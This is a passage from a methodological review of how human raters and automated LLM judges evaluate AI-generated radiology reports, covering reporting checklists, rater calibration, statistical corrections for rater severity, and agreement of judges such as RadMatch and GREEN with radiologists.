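- **MI-CLEAR-LLM** is a checklist for studies of LLM accuracy in healthcare. Park, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports*, updated it to eight categories, such as the model's version and the prompts. None of them concerns human raters. The checklist's advice on blinding is about whether the people who adapted the model had seen the test data.
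- **CLAIM**, the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging, last updated in 2024, covers the people who label the reference standard, meaning the answers that count as correct. It has no specific items for people who rate generated text. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (2026) points out that it also doesn't fully reflect how LLMs behave, since they can give different outputs for the same input.
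- **TRIPOD-LLM**, published in 2025, has an item on subjective assessment that applies to every type of LLM study. It requires the assessors' qualifications, instructions, relevant demographics and agreement.
- **QUEST**, the framework by Tam and colleagues, is mainly advice on how to run an evaluation. It recommends six raters for clinical uses, although its worked example on emergency notes sets the minimum at seven.
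- **GRRAS**, the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies, dates from 2011 and has 15 items. *Handheld Dynamometer for Hamstring Strength Test Using Two Different Hand Placements/Methods*, a study of muscle testing, reproduces the checklist.

The table compares the three guidelines that deal most directly with raters. A dash means the guideline has no specific item on the subject.

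| Detail | TRIPOD-LLM | QUEST | GRRAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialty, certification, years since training | Qualifications | Background, when planning the panel | Training and experience |
| Relevant case volume | – | – | Partly, as experience |
| Language | Partly, as demographics | – | – |
| Familiarity with LLMs | – | – | – |
| Training for the task | Instructions | Recommends training | Partly, as training |
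| Number of reports rated | – | Recommends sample sizes | Yes |
| Material seen | – | – | Availability of clinical information |
| Blinding | – | Yes | Yes |
| Rater's conflicts of interest | – | – | – |
| Scores by rater | Agreement only | Agreement only | Agreement, and detailed results if possible |

A study could therefore follow all five guidelines without revealing that its raters had worked for the developer. Journals usually require authors to declare such ties, but raters are often not authors.

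GRRAS covers the most, though it predates LLMs by a decade. One of its items is the rater population, the wider group that the raters represent. *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)* recommends defining this population before a study begins. Two chest radiologists from one teaching hospital can't easily represent all radiologists, and no later analysis can correct that.

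In *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues (2026) describe plans for a review that will inform a successor to GRRAS. For LLM studies, Mese, Akinci D’Antonoli and colleagues (2026) published a 44-item checklist, *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*, which has a section on evaluating the output.

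### The two radiologists in the Lingshu evaluation

In *Lingshu*, Xu, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe their raters in more detail than many developers do. They built Lingshu-Med, a medical vision-language model, mainly at Alibaba's DAMO Academy, basing it on the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-VL. Two board-certified radiologists compared it with Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-4.1. One was an associate chief radiologist with 12 years' experience after residency, and the other was a senior attending with 7. Neither had helped develop Lingshu-Med or knew which model had produced which text.

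Each radiologist rated three models' responses to 50 diagnosis cases and 50 report-writing cases, scoring every response from 1 to 5 on six qualities. This came to 300 responses and 1,800 scores per radiologist. Lingshu-Med had the highest average on every quality in both tasks.

Xu and colleagues don't say whether the radiologists saw the images, which is the most important missing detail. The radiologists would have needed them to rate two of the qualities, safety and completeness, which covered invented content and significant omissions. The paper also doesn't give the radiologists' subspecialties. The report-writing cases came from collections of chest X-rays, which most radiologists can read, but the paper's example of a diagnosis case is a retinal scan, which an eye doctor would normally read. If many of the 50 diagnosis cases were like it, the radiologists were judging outside their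 field.

Raters also scored "clinical actionability", which covered whether the proposed management plan was appropriate. Xu and colleagues conclude from the scores that Lingshu-Med's output is more immediately useful to clinicians, but no referring doctor took part.

The blinding may also have been incomplete. Xu and colleagues hid the models' names behind random labels, but in the paper's sample report, Qwen2.5-VL uses numbered headings and bold type while Lingshu-Med uses plain sentences. If the radiologists saw the text in that form, they could have learned to tell the two models apart within a few cases.

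The radiologists' average weighted kappa was 0.64, which the paper describes as substantial agreement. They gave identical scores 36% of the time and scores within one point of each other, on a five-point scale, 81% of the time. Kappa could be that high with this much disagreement only if the scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points or more. The radiologists may have agreed mainly that one model was much worse than the others. Reporting kappa for each model, along with each radiologist's own scores, would show whether they also agreed on which of Lingshu-Med's reports were better.

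Xu and colleagues don't name the radiologists' hospital or mention any pay or training for the task. Two of the paper's authors work at Zhejiang Cancer Hospital, so a reader might wonder whether the raters are their colleagues. A short entry for each rater would answer most of these questions. An invented one for an evaluation of chest X-ray reports might be:

> Radiologist 1 is a board-certified chest subspecialist who finished residency 12 years ago, reads about 6,000 chest X-rays a year, reports in English and uses a chatbot weekly. This radiologist works at a different hospital from all the authors and received an hourly fee from a university grant. After practising on ten reports, the radiologist rated 150 with access to the X-ray but not to the patient's history or the source of the report. The average score was 3.6.

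## Training raters and keeping their scores consistent

Even well-chosen raters can mean different things by the same score. The three psychiatrists who rated chatbot answers did, even though they had a written scale and had practiced together. Researchers can prevent some of these differences with a clearer scale and better training, and can correct some of the rest afterwards if they plan for it before rating begins.

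### One criterion, written badly and well

"Accuracy, 1 to 5" is a bad criterion for rating generated chest X-ray reports because it leaves each rater to decide whether an omission counts, whether clumsy wording matters, and whether one dangerous error outweighs nine correct sentences.

A better version starts with instructions: "Compare the findings with the X-ray. Count false statements and missing findings. Ignore wording and length, which have their own criterion. Score the report by its most serious error, however good the rest is." It then gives each score an anchor, which is a description of what earns that score, with an example:

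| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | No false statements or missing findings | Mentions the pneumonia, the small effusion and the normal heart size |
| 4 | An error that would not change the patient's care | Omits an old, healed rib fracture |
| 3 | An error that could change follow-up but not today's treatment | Omits the small effusion beside the pneumonia |
| 2 | An error that could change today's treatment | Describes the lung with pneumonia as clear |
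| 1 | An error that could put the patient in immediate danger | Omits a large pneumothorax |

On this scale the invented pneumonia report gets a 3, because it omits the effusion. Its thirty-word sentence about the heart makes no difference.

Anchors can still combine correctness and depth in one score. In *Reasoning vs. conventional large language models for BI-RADS educational questions answering*, three breast radiologists used a five-point scale on which 3 meant a partly correct answer or an incomplete explanation, 4 meant a correct answer with a comprehensive explanation, and 5 meant a correct answer with extra clinical insight. A correct but brief answer could therefore get the same 3 as a partly wrong one. Scoring correctness and depth separately would avoid this.

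A scale can also have too many points. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) describes a large collection of social media comments that people had rated for hatefulness. The collection's creators reduced some of the five-point questions to two points because the raters hadn't used the middle scores in a consistent order. If the radiologists in a pilot can't tell a 3 from a 4, merging the two scores loses little information.

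### Calibration before and during rating

Calibration works best in a fixed order:

1. Write the guide. Besides the criteria, it should settle predictable problems, such as how to score "unchanged since the last X-ray" when raters can't see the last X-ray.
2. Attach a full example report to each scale point. The examples should come from outside the study, so that no rater starts with an agreed score for a study report. The BI-RADS researchers wrote theirs specially.
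3. Have every rater score the same pilot set alone, perhaps 20 reports. It should include poor and borderline reports, since agreement on excellent ones doesn't show where raters draw the line.
4. Discuss the reports with the widest spread of scores, with the scans open. Raters should give their reasons as well as their scores.
5. Revise the guide and add each decision to it, with the case that prompted it.
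6. Test the raters on about 20 fresh reports. On the pilot reports they could simply remember the discussion. The researchers should set the pass mark beforehand, such as average scores within 0.3 points of each other.
7. Start the real rating, and leave the guide alone. If a later case forces a change, someone has to rescore the earlier reports it affects.

If three radiologists each take five minutes per report, rating the 40 practice reports and discussing them for an hour takes 13 hours of their combined time, or $6,500 at $500 an hour. Rating 400 reports would take them 100 hours, so calibration adds about an eighth to the cost.

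Raters' standards can still shift once they have started scoring. Thampy, Callanan and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on examiners who watch students and clinicians perform clinical tasks in *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*. They note that examiners' judgements can shift because of fatigue, adaptation, or contrast with the previous candidate. Similarly, a mediocre radiology report may look good to a rater who has just read three bad ones.

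Researchers can detect this drift with hidden repeats, which are reports that the same rater scores again later without being told, or with shared reports, which go to every rater at intervals through the study. Both checks can reveal when one radiologist becomes stricter. If the whole panel becomes stricter together, only the repeats will reveal it, because the raters still agree with one another.

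Re-scoring a few reports isn't enough to detect a small drift in a rater's scores. If the differences between a rater's first and second scores for the same report have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, a drift of less than about half a point can't be distinguished from chance with ten repeats.

Repeat ratings can also reveal a criterion that raters can't apply consistently. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan et al., 2025) had six physicians rate answers to patients' medical questions, then rate six of the answers again at the end. After the researchers merged the five-point scale into three levels, the physicians' repeat ratings matched their first ones 97% of the time for correctness, but only 47% of the time for whether the answer communicated the risks. Six answers are too few for precise percentages, but raters who can't reproduce their own ratings are unlikely to agree with each other.

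### Frame-of-reference training

In frame-of-reference training, raters practise on examples whose scores experts have already agreed on. They score each example, compare their score with the agreed one and learn why the experts chose it. With the invented pneumonia report, a rater who gave a 4 would learn that the agreed score was 3 and that omissions count. The ordinary pilot discussion above doesn't give raters an expert score to aim for.

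Psychologists developed the method mainly for rating people's performance at work. The training can be short. *Beyond rating accuracy* (Gorman, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) combined four studies in which a total of 302 students learned in about 45 minutes to rate executives in a role-play. A trainer described behaviour at each level of the scale, the students rated a practice video, and the trainer then explained the target scores.

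*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated a 1994 meta-analysis with more than four times as many studies and found that the method improves raters' accuracy in that field. The size of the gain depends on how researchers define accuracy. It was largest for whether raters put people in the right order on each criterion and for how accurately they registered what a person had done. Both skills are also useful for comparing radiology reports.

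The results for clinical examiners are less encouraging. Nearly all the calibration methods in the 20 studies that Thampy and colleagues reviewed used a frame of reference, and their effects were inconsistent. In the largest trial, which had 171 assessors from 12 medical schools, one group spent 35 minutes on an excellent and a borderline example with explained scores before scoring two new performances. They were no more accurate overall than the untrained group. They scored the borderline performance more accurately, and the outlying examiners moved closer to the rest, but these were secondary results and the test included only one borderline performance.

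A smaller trial by Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues (2023), *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy*, had a better result. None of its 36 physical therapists had examined students in this way before. Those who received two 90-minute training sessions scored more accurately than those who only studied the scale, and they remained more accurate a month later. According to Thampy and colleagues, therapists who were already accurate gained nothing.

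Experience may explain much of the contrast. Students who have never rated an executive have no standard to give up, whereas doctors who have examined for years have their own and can dismiss an agreed score if its justification seems weak. If so, frame-of-reference training should help residents more than attendings, and it should concentrate on borderline reports. None of the trials tested this on radiology reports.

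Training also tends to make examiners stricter, sometimes without making them more accurate. In one study in the review, trained physicians gave lower marks than untrained ones but came no closer to the expert panel's scores. If a panel replaces a trained rater with an untrained one halfway through an evaluation, the model's scores may therefore rise only because the new rater is more lenient.

### Rating whole answers or single sentences

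A rater can give one score to a whole text or score it sentence by sentence. Bologna and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 patient questions, each answered by a physician, GPT-4 and Meta's open model Llama 3.1. Three of six physician raters scored each answer twice, once as a whole and once by judging up to six randomly chosen sentences in the context of the full answer.

The table gives Randolph's kappa, which assumes that chance agreement depends only on the number of possible scores. For the last column, the researchers combined the sentence scores into a yes-or-no verdict on the answer.

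| Criterion | Whole answer | Single sentences | Sentences combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Agreement on correctness rose, but agreement on relevance fell by more than half. Raters can usually check a claim on its own, but they need the surrounding sentences to judge its relevance. Risks were difficult to rate either way, because raters have to think of a missing warning themselves.

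The gain on correctness is probably smaller than it looks. The physicians judged nearly all the sentences correct, and Randolph's kappa, like Gwet's AC1, stays high when almost everything gets the same score.

The rating method also changed how physicians compared with GPT-4. On a scale from 0 to 1, the physicians' answers scored 0.78 for correctness when rated whole and 0.99 when rated sentence by sentence, while GPT-4's scored 0.92 and 0.98. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers mistook the greater length of the models' answers for correctness. These raters may also have marked the shorter answers down for omissions, which can't be measured by rating individual sentences.

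Rating an answer's sentences took 460 seconds on average, compared with 239 for rating the whole answer. Scoring only three sentences took about as long as a whole-answer rating, and the results correlated with the six-sentence scores at above 0.8. But the three sentences were among the six, and this overlap alone would produce a correlation of about 0.7 even if the scores for sentences in the same answer were unrelated.

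Partial rating is therefore better for estimating average quality than for finding dangerous errors. If one of six sentences is wrong, a rater who checks three at random will miss it half the time. For a radiology report, raters could check every statement in the findings separately and judge the usefulness of the report as a whole. They would still need the scan, or a list of the findings the report should contain, to catch the missing effusion.

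### Correcting for a strict rater

Suppose raters A and B score the same 20 reports, and A's scores average 4.2 while B's average 3.4. A then rates reports from system X, and B rates reports from system Y. If the two systems are equally good, X will still score about 0.8 points higher.

The difference can even reverse a ranking:

| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Average on the 20 shared reports | 4.2 | 3.4 |
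| Average on the rater's own system | 4.1 (X) | 3.7 (Y) |
| Correction towards the middle of the two raters | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Corrected average | 3.7 (X) | 4.1 (Y) |

X leads by 0.4 points before the correction, and Y leads by 0.4 after it.

A mixed-effects model makes the same adjustment for any number of raters and reports. It treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + system + rater + report + residual

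The shared reports let the model estimate the rater term separately from the system term. With only two raters, analysts should estimate a fixed difference between them, because two people provide little information about how much raters vary in general.

The correction removes a bias but adds uncertainty. If the gap between A's and B's scores for the same report has a standard deviation of 0.8, the average gap estimated from 20 shared reports has a standard error of 0.18 points. Suppose each rater also scored 50 reports from their assigned system, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The 95% confidence interval for Y's lead would run from about −0.1 to 0.9, so Y may not be better. Having both raters score both systems would avoid most of this problem.

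Simple subtraction also fails near the ends of a scale. Adding 0.4 to a 5 from rater B gives 5.4, which doesn't exist. The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, works with the odds of getting one score rather than the score just below it:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here P_k is the probability that a report gets score k, θ is the report's quality, δ is the criterion's difficulty, α is the rater's severity, and τ_k is the difficulty of the step up to score k.

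If θ − δ − τ is 1 for a report at the step from 3 to 4, a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5 has log odds of 1.5 of scoring it a 4 rather than a 3. When that rater gives one of those two scores, it will be a 4 about 82% of the time, compared with about 62% for a strict rater with a severity of 0.5. The researchers use the model to estimate θ from all the scores at once, and they compare systems on θ instead of on raw averages.

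In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) applied the model to 6,312 ratings by 15 raters of news summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models. A language model trained on human feedback ranked third among the language models on raw averages. It rose to second in an analysis with no term for raters, and adding the raters' severity changed the order further. The corrected order is uncertain because the researchers had to fit the model separately for each source.

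Both kinds of correction assume that a rater is equally strict with every system and throughout the study. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found that the same rater's strictness varied between sources, although some estimates came from small samples. Suppose B is 0.8 points stricter than A on the shared reports but only 0.3 points stricter on Y's, because Y seldom makes the omissions that B minds most. On A's scale, Y would average 4.0 to X's 4.1, and X would lead again. The researchers might notice this difference in strictness if they took ten of the shared reports from each system.

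The correction also doesn't show whether the 20 reports deserved 4.2 or 3.4, because it only puts A and B on the same scale.

Analysts can check how well the model fits. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) compared predicted ratings with actual ones, checked that the estimates differed enough to distinguish the rated summaries, and confirmed that raters had used all five scores. Sachdeva and Boudol treat a poor fit as information about the raters or the scale, and warn against adding terms until the fit improves. If one radiologist's scores fit badly, the first step is to read that radiologist's comments.

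### Consensus or an average

When raters disagree about a report, researchers can average their scores or ask them to agree on one. Averaging reduces random error and doesn't require the raters to meet. In *Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three specialists with a manual and examples, then had them score 120 chatbot answers independently. Across five qualities, the ICC ranged from 0.535 to 0.759 for a single specialist and from 0.775 to 0.904 for the average of three.

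Averaging doesn't correct the score when most of the panel missed the same error. Suppose three radiologists give the invented pneumonia report 5, 5 and 3, and only the third noticed that it omits the effusion. The average is 4.3, which is too high under the anchors. If the three discussed the report for two minutes with the X-ray open, they would probably all agree on 3.

Discussion works less well for matters of opinion, such as whether a report is too long, because the agreed score may be the most senior rater's. Having the junior rater speak first reduces this risk, but it is usually simpler to average the scores for matters of opinion and discuss only matters of fact.

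In either case, the raters should score alone first, and the researchers should calculate agreement from those scores. After a consensus meeting, every rater has the same score, so agreement is perfect however much they differed beforehand. In *Multimodal Large Language Models for Prognostic Prediction in Cervical Cancer*, two senior radiologists independently scored 18 generated reports against reference reports on 14 items, and only then discussed the items they disagreed on.

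A paper that reports only consensus labels can make errors look easier to recognise than they are. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, two senior radiologists checked hospital reports for errors and later settled their differences. At one hospital, they had initially agreed on 97.9% of reports, but their agreement on which reports contained an error was only 79.4%. When one of them marked a report as faulty, the other had passed it about a fifth of the time.

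### Training away real differences

Thampy and colleagues raise a more basic objection to calibration, which is that most training programmes assume each performance has a true score and that an examiner who departs from it is mistaken. When examiners become stricter after training, they may have moved closer to a sound standard or suppressed a legitimate professional judgement, and agreement could rise in either case.

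*Guidelines*, a 2017 article on observing medical trainees at work, says that an assessor who is an expert in interviewing patients may give interviewing unusual weight, and that such habits aren't necessarily unhelpful if they rest on good evidence. On a radiology panel, the rater who treats many infected effusions has a similar reason to consider the missing effusion more serious than the other raters do. Training that rater to give a 3 like everyone else would make the panel's scores more consistent, but they would no longer reflect that rater's clinical experience.

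Calibration should standardise the meaning of the scale and leave clinical judgments to each rater. Raters can all accept that 2 means "an error that could change today's treatment" and still decide for themselves whether omitting an effusion is such an error. A rater who thinks it is can give a 2 and explain why. If the researchers keep individual scores and reasons, readers can later see, for example, that two chest specialists gave a 2 while four general radiologists gave a 3.

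The separation isn't perfect, because scoring an example involves a clinical judgment. The anchors above list the small effusion under 3, and a trainer who calls every other score wrong has settled the clinical question before the study begins. Agreed scores are safest for examples where a different score would be a clear mistake, such as a report that puts the pneumonia in the wrong lung. For contested examples, the guide can give the range of scores that experts chose and their reasons. Those experts should include referring doctors if the scale covers treatment.

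Splitting a criterion into two questions removes some disagreements. In the psychiatrists' case, researchers could have asked whether the answer reminded the user that the chatbot was an AI, and then whether it needed to. All three psychiatrists could have agreed on the first question and disagreed only on the second.

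## Using automated judges to extend a small expert panel

Calibration makes raters more consistent but doesn't give them more time. An LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output, can read far more reports than any panel. RadMatch, a judge that runs on two consumer graphics cards, scored 300 CT reports in about 20 minutes. If two radiologists each read all 300 at five minutes per report, they would need 50 hours in total.

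That speed is useful only if the judge's scores are close to what experts would have given. Researchers still need a small panel to check this, but the panel no longer has to rate every report.

### How RadMatch scores a report

Suppose the reference report for the pneumonia patient is: "Right lower lobe pneumonia with a small right pleural effusion. Normal heart size. No pneumothorax." The method in *RadMatch* would compare it with the invented report, which omits the effusion, in four steps:

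1. Split both reports into findings. A language model lists every finding and records whether it is normal, which side it is on, any measurement or change, and how urgent it is (critical, urgent, notable or routine). The reference has four findings and the generated report has three.
2. Match the findings. The model pairs findings that describe the same thing in different words, so "Normal heart size" matches the thirty-word sentence about the heart. The effusion has no match. The model also pairs contradictory statements, so a false "no effusion" would count as one error instead of two.
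3. Classify the differences. Fixed rules and the language model compare each pair on ten attributes, such as location, severity and size. Every finding is then labelled correct, partly correct, incorrect, missing or unsupported.
4. Count the errors. An error is clinically significant if the finding is critical, urgent or notable. If the model ranks the effusion as notable, the report has one significant error.

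Urgency depends partly on why the doctor ordered the scan. Omitting "no pulmonary embolism" is a critical error if the scan was meant to look for an embolism, but a report can leave out a routine normal statement without error.

RadMatch treats anything missing from the reference as absent from the scan. If the model correctly reports a nodule that the radiologist left out, RadMatch counts it as an unsupported finding.

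### Agreement with radiologists

Kendall's tau measures how far a judge and a radiologist put reports in the same order. For every pair of reports, it checks whether both find more errors in the same one. If there are no ties:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. A tau of 0.8 means 90% of pairs are in the same order. Error counts often tie, so the papers use a version called tau-b, which adjusts the denominator for ties.

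| Test set | Errors counted | RadMatch and radiologists | Radiologists with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal, chest X-rays | All | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| RadPref, chest X-rays | All | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| RadPref, chest X-rays | Significant | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT | All | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT | Significant | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The last row doesn't mean that RadMatch finds significant errors better than a radiologist does. Mistakes in both radiologists' counts lower their agreement with each other, but only one radiologist's mistakes would lower agreement with a perfect judge. If those mistakes are independent and the counts roughly follow a normal distribution, radiologists who agree with each other at 0.40 would agree with a perfect judge at about 0.56. For all errors on CT, agreement with a perfect judge would be about 0.78, well above RadMatch's 0.53.

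Tau also does not measure the size of the counts. On RadEval's expert set of 624 chest X-ray reports, RadMatch found an average of 2.18 significant errors per report, while the radiologists found 3.94. RadMatch's count also depends on its language model. On ReXVal, it found 1.62 errors per report with GPT-4.1 and 1.41 with Claude Opus 5.5, although tau was almost the same. A rule such as "accept reports with no more than one error" would therefore be stricter with GPT-4.1.

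Three radiologists also checked RadMatch's individual decisions on 60 studies. They confirmed 98.5% of its matches and 93.6% of the errors it counted. Of the 100 errors it had labeled significant, however, they confirmed only 75 as significant, downgraded 21 to insignificant, and rejected four. The radiologists saw each decision before judging it, so they may have accepted some that they wouldn't have made themselves.

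RadMatch's separate steps don't improve agreement overall. Asking the same language model a single question, how many significant errors a report contained, gave a tau of 0.81 on ReXVal and 0.42 for significant errors on CT. For all errors on CT, the single question had a tau of 0.66, higher than RadMatch's.

But the answers to that question correlated with the radiologists' counts of insignificant errors on CT (tau 0.46) as strongly as with their counts of significant ones. RadMatch's count of significant errors distinguished the two better, with a tau of only 0.17 for insignificant errors. RadMatch also produces a list of findings that a radiologist can check.

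### GREEN, CRIMSON and VERT

Three other judges also compare a generated report with a reference. GREEN counts errors in six categories and calculates a score from them. CRIMSON takes the patient's details into account and weights errors by their clinical significance. VERT prompts a language model for the same error counts as GREEN but has the model give the overall score directly.

In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues introduced VERT and tested all three judges on two datasets. One was the 148 chest X-ray studies in RadEval's expert set that have a findings section. The other was RaTE-Eval, which covers nine types of imaging and gives each report an expert score from 0 to 5. The table shows tau from their tests with GPT-4.1 mini, alongside results from *RadMatch*.

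| Test set | Source | GREEN | CRIMSON | VERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal, all errors | *RadMatch* | 0.63 | 0.65 | – |
| MetricEval-BodyCT, significant errors | *RadMatch* | 0.16 | 0.35 | – |
| RadEval, chest X-rays | Bologna and colleagues | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| RaTE-Eval, nine types of imaging | Bologna and colleagues | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.45 |

CRIMSON is ahead of GREEN in the first two rows and behind it in the last two. This may be partly because *RadMatch* ran CRIMSON with GPT-5.2, a stronger model than GPT-4.1 mini. A result for "CRIMSON" is hard to interpret without the name of the language model, because a judge's name refers only to its method.

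VERT's lead over GREEN is small but fairly consistent. With GPT-4.1, VERT's tau on RaTE-Eval ranged from 0.36 for CT scans of blood vessels to 0.56 for other CT scans, with X-rays at 0.53.

Developers built most of these judges for chest X-ray reports, so good results there may not carry over to other scans. Body CT reports are longer and contain more findings and measurements for a judge to match. They also often mention harmless incidental findings, so the judge must decide more often whether a finding is significant.

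Results don't always carry over between sets of chest X-rays. RadMatch's tau falls from 0.79 on ReXVal, where the candidate reports come from other patients, to 0.52 on RadEval's expert set, where models wrote the candidate reports.

A judge's agreement with experts also depends on the task the experts were given. When Bologna and colleagues simply added up the errors that GREEN found, tau was 0.56 on RadEval, where radiologists had counted errors, but 0.20 on RaTE-Eval, where experts had given an overall score. They then trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, on RaTE-Eval. It reached 0.58 on new reports from that dataset, higher than any other judge they tested, but only 0.19 on RadEval.

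The judges were particularly weak at detecting omissions. Bologna and colleagues inserted one to three errors into RaTE-Eval reports and asked the judges to count them. The judges found most of the false findings but undercounted missing findings whenever there was more than one.

Judges can also be too strict about wording. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 400 pairs of chest X-ray reports from ReEvalMed. Half of the pairs contained a clinically significant error, and the other half differed only in harmless ways.

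| Judge | Significant errors caught | Harmless differences accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 42.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.5% | 8.0% |
| CRIMSON | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| GREEN | 53.5% | 41.5% |

Qwen3-8B caught nearly every significant error mainly because it labeled almost everything significant. A test containing only faulty reports would have made it look excellent. The results for CRIMSON and GREEN are probably somewhat inflated, because Lu and colleagues chose the cutoffs for both using the same 400 pairs.

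Using a newer language model as the judge may not improve agreement with radiologists much. On ReXVal, RadMatch reached 0.82 with GPT-6 Astra and 0.79 with Gemma 4 31B, an open model small enough to run on consumer graphics cards. Agreement on ReXVal is already close to that between radiologists, so the dataset may no longer be able to distinguish good judges from better ones.

### Why longer reports can make a judge look good

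A judge can get a respectable tau from report length alone, without assessing quality. *RadRef* reports that when all 200 ReXVal reports are pooled, the radiologists' error counts correlate with report length at a tau of 0.55. A likely reason is that patients with more abnormalities tend to have longer reports, which offer more opportunities for error.

*RadMatch* reports a similar warning sign. Using only the word count of each candidate report as a metric reached 0.59 on ReXVal, not far below GREEN and CRIMSON. On RadEval's expert set, word count reached 0.24, about the same as CRIMSON. On MetricEval-BodyCT it reached only 0.02, because the researchers had kept length balanced across reports with few and many errors.

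*RadRef* addresses this problem by comparing only reports on the same X-ray, so that every comparison involves the same patient. A judge is right about a pair if it gives the better score to the report in which radiologists found fewer errors, which random guessing would do half the time.

BLEU-4, an older metric that counts matching word sequences, ordered 70.7% of pairs correctly when reports on different patients were pooled, but only 45.1% when both reports were on the same X-ray. GREEN ordered 73.9% of same-X-ray pairs correctly and CRIMSON 76.9%, so both measure more than length. In a similar test on RadEval's expert set, RadMatch's lead over CRIMSON shrank from 0.27 to 0.10.

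RadRef is a judge that doesn't need a reference report, so a hospital could use it before a radiologist has written one. A vision-language model estimates from the X-ray how likely each of 69 findings is, and RadRef checks the report's claims against those estimates. It gave equal scores to 38% of the pairs of reports on the same X-ray and put 73.1% of the remaining pairs in the right order.

The method depends heavily on how well the model reads the image. With a smaller vision-language model, only 43.3% of pairs were in the right order. Even with the better model, 23.4% of radiologists' reports scored lower than an empty report would. RadRef also doesn't check the side or severity of a finding, so it would miss the error if a report put pneumonia in the wrong lung.

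### Whose judgement a judge reproduces

When experts disagree, an automated judge can't match all of them. *Blinded Radiologist and LLM-Based Evaluation of LLM-Generated Japanese Translations* (Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues, 2026) compared two Japanese translations of each of 150 English chest CT reports. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced one translation. For the other, a resident corrected a GPT-4o mini translation, and a board-certified radiologist then refined it.

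A board-certified radiologist, a fifth-year resident and three LLM judges chose the better of two translations or called them equal, without knowing which was which. The table shows their choices on overall quality and their agreement, measured by weighted kappa.

| Rater | Chose DeepSeek's translation | Kappa with the radiologist | Kappa with the resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 51% | – | 0.02 |
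| Resident | 21% | 0.02 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 91% | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The automated judges hardly reproduced either doctor's judgement. GPT-5 agreed with the radiologist in 52% of cases and with the resident in 28%, but a judge that always chose DeepSeek's translation would have agreed with the radiologist in 51% and the resident in 21%. GPT-5's higher agreement with the radiologist is therefore little evidence that it had learned the more senior doctor's standard.

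DeepSeek was judging its own translations, but the other two judges chose them almost as often, so favouring its own work can't be the whole explanation. The judges often praised the translations as "concise" or "natural", which suggests that style influenced their choices. In one report, DeepSeek translated "sequela fibrotic changes", meaning scarring left by an earlier illness, as something close to "prognostic symptom". Two judges praised the terminology, and GPT-5 didn't mention the mistake.

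The low agreement between the two doctors may reflect how similar the translations were rather than poor rating. Both told Yamagishi and colleagues afterwards that many of the translations were nearly indistinguishable and that they had chosen based on small differences in wording. The automated judges chose DeepSeek's translation much more consistently, despite the slight differences.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* gives better evidence of bias, because ten physicians and nine LLM judges assessed exam answers from five models. It compared each judge's verdicts on its own answers with verdicts on the same answers by judges from other model families. Four of the five models marked their own answers correct more often than the other judges did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, marked its own answers correct 4 points less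 often.

This doesn't fully establish that models score their own output too favourably, because the calculation doesn't subtract a judge's general leniency. A judge that gives every model high scores would also give itself high scores. Either way, a developer whose model is also the judge could get an inflated score.

The physicians and judges also differed in how often they abstained, which both could do if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two judges that agreed most with the physicians, abstained on none of the 19,000 answers. A hospital therefore couldn't rely on these judges to pass difficult cases to a human.

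### Replacing one rater with a model

One way to test whether an automated judge is good enough is to substitute it for each human rater on the panel in turn and calculate how much agreement changes on average. Verdone and colleagues did this with GPT-4o in their study of breast reports. If agreement stays about the same, the model agrees with the panel about as well as a typical member does.

In the German study, each physician's verdicts agreed with the consensus of the other nine at an average kappa of 0.71. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the consensus of all ten at 0.69, so it was about as close to the panel as an average member.

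An automated judge can agree with human raters as well as they agree with each other and still be wrong. When the raters barely agree, almost any replacement will pass this test. In the translation study, the radiologist and the resident agreed on overall quality at a kappa of 0.02. Kappa rose to 0.12 when GPT-5 replaced the resident and to 0.08 when it replaced the radiologist. GPT-5 therefore passed both times, although it chose DeepSeek's translation in 83% of cases and overlooked the mistranslation.

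An automated judge that agrees closely with the panel may share the panel's mistakes, such as missing a fracture that the reference report omits. A judge could also miss every pneumothorax and still have high overall agreement, because pneumothorax is rare and the judge matches the panel on common findings.

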